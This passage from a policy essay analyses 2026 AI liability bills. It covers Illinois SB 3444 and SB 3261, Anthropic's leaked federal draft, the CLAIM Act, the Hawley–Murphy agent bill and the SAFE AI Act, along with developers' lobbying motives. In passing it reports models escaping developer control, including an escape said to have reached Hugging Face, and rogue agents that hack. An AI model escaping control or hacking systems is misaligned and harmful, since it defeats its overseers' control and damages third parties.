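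Still, SB 3444 would have protected Anthropic too, so the company was opposing a reduction in its own exposure. This is some evidence against the idea that every developer wants as little liability as possible. But Anthropic gave up little by opposing the bill, because it was unlikely to pass. An advocacy group that opposed the bill told Wired that 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled were against exempting AI companies from liability. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Bill Cunningham, wrote in April that it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief".

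Both bills were before the Illinois legislature that month. By October, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) was citing a different measure, SB 315, as the state's law on frontier AI.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one.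 The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

By Anthropic's account, its draft bill would not have limited damages. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft preserved state common law on liability and that its thresholds did not absolve companies.

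Anthropic's position had therefore changed little since 2024. It accepted liability after a catastrophe and wanted tight limits on what the government could do beforehand. A company would prefer this arrangement if it feared a government order more than a lawsuit, and Anthropic had reason to after the June order that took its two newest models offline. At its third-quarter rate, a one-month ban on all its models would cost it about $5.6 billion in revenue. A 2 percent chance of such a ban would mean an expected loss of $112 million, compared with expected damages of about $100 million for a developer in the running example with a 30 percent chance of being held liable and no cap on damages.

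Hashim thinks the company put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The draft set no standards for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves, and it required courts to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer. Cimino replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused, but he agreed that the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody uses the power. He promised to revise the language on state laws.

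### Bills that would widen liability

Other legislators want developers to pay for more harms. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make developers liable for harm their agents cause even if the developers had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove a lack of reasonable care, so developers would be more likely to be held liable.

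Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill on October 1. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the main federal law against hacking, which is hard to apply to an agent because it requires proof of intent. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. Murphy said executives might go to prison, and a cap on damages would not reduce that threat. Hawley expects the bill to make companies give safety more attention.

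The SAFE AI Act combines liability with regulation. Its outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on November 19, includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That liability would cover an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face, but perhaps not a user's deliberate cyberattack. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

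| Proposal | Effect on developers' liability | Developers' stated positions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | State could seek penalties, mainly after harm in the final version | Anthropic cautiously favorable after changes; OpenAI and Meta opposed | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 3444 | None for certain catastrophes without intent or recklessness | OpenAI in favor; Anthropic opposed | In an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 |
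| SB 3261 | Liability for serious harm to children | Anthropic in favor | Before the Illinois legislature in April 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | State liability law stays, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's own proposal | Discussion draft; Anthropic promised revisions |
| CLAIM Act | Liability for agents' harm despite reasonable care | None reported | Discussion draft |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for agents' hacking | OpenAI noncommittal | Announced in October 2026; not law |
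| SAFE AI Act | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | None reported | Discussion draft |

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declined an invitation to Hawley's September hearing on rogue agents. In a statement to Roll Call, the company supported federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" but took no position on liability (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

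Support for liability can also be a way to resist regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) cites legal experts who doubt that existing law is strong enough. If those experts are right, a developer could endorse liability because it expects to pay little.

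### Why developers lobby as they do

Fear of damages is the simplest explanation for OpenAI's support of SB 3444, and it fits the bill's main provision, which removes damages that a developer would otherwise have to pay. It explains Anthropic's positions less well. A cap is worth more to a company that can pay large judgments, so Anthropic should have become more eager to limit liability as it grew richer. Instead, it opposed the Illinois liability shield and left state liability law alone in its own draft.

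OpenAI's explanation that differing state rules are a burden has some support in SB 3444 itself. Developers could comply by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency, and the law would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules. But a company can want uniform rules without wanting immunity. Congress could create uniform rules by making every developer strictly liable and overriding state tort law. OpenAI's concern about differing state rules is probably sincere if it would support such a law, but if it would support only uniform protection from liability, then avoiding damages matters more to it than uniformity.

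Senate negotiators have discussed a package that could provide a similar test. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, combined with an override of state AI laws. Developers' private requests for changes would show which part mattered more to them. If they were willing to give up the override for a weaker duty, that would suggest they feared liability.

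Developers may also lobby to gain an advantage over competitors. SB 3444 would protect only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations or more than $100 million of computing power, so smaller developers would remain liable. The benefit to larger companies is modest because a small developer could escape most of a billion-dollar judgment through bankruptcy. Developers' positions on compulsory insurance would be a better test of this motive. A large developer seeking to burden smaller ones would support it even if premiums rose with risk, while one that mainly feared paying for harm would resist paying premiums of its own. The children's provision in SB 3261 fits the competitive motive better, although its likely target was a competitor of similar size.

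Anthropic's support for liability doesn't seem to be only for show. Public image could explain why it opposed a shield that most voters disliked, but the leak revealed what the company was asking for in private, and the private draft matched its public position on damages. The draft was weaker on the government's power to block models than many people expected from a company known for caution, so Anthropic may support liability because it worries less about lawsuits than about regulators.

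Investors' reactions could help separate these motives now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. If the shares fell on news that the CLAIM Act was advancing but barely moved on news about overriding state disclosure laws, that would be evidence that investors care more about damages than about a patchwork of state laws. As with the *Bestfoods* ruling, though, share prices would show only what investors valued, not whether companies changed their conduct.

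Internal records of release decisions would be better evidence about conduct. They could link liability directly to precaution if they showed that a developer had extended testing because its lawyers estimated a larger judgment, or had dropped a test after a liability shield became likely. A change in national law would also help if researchers could compare the same developer's testing for harms the shield covered and harms it did not. Under SB 3444, for example, they could have compared precautions against an escaped agent, which the bill covered, with precautions against cyberattacks directed by users, which it mostly did not.
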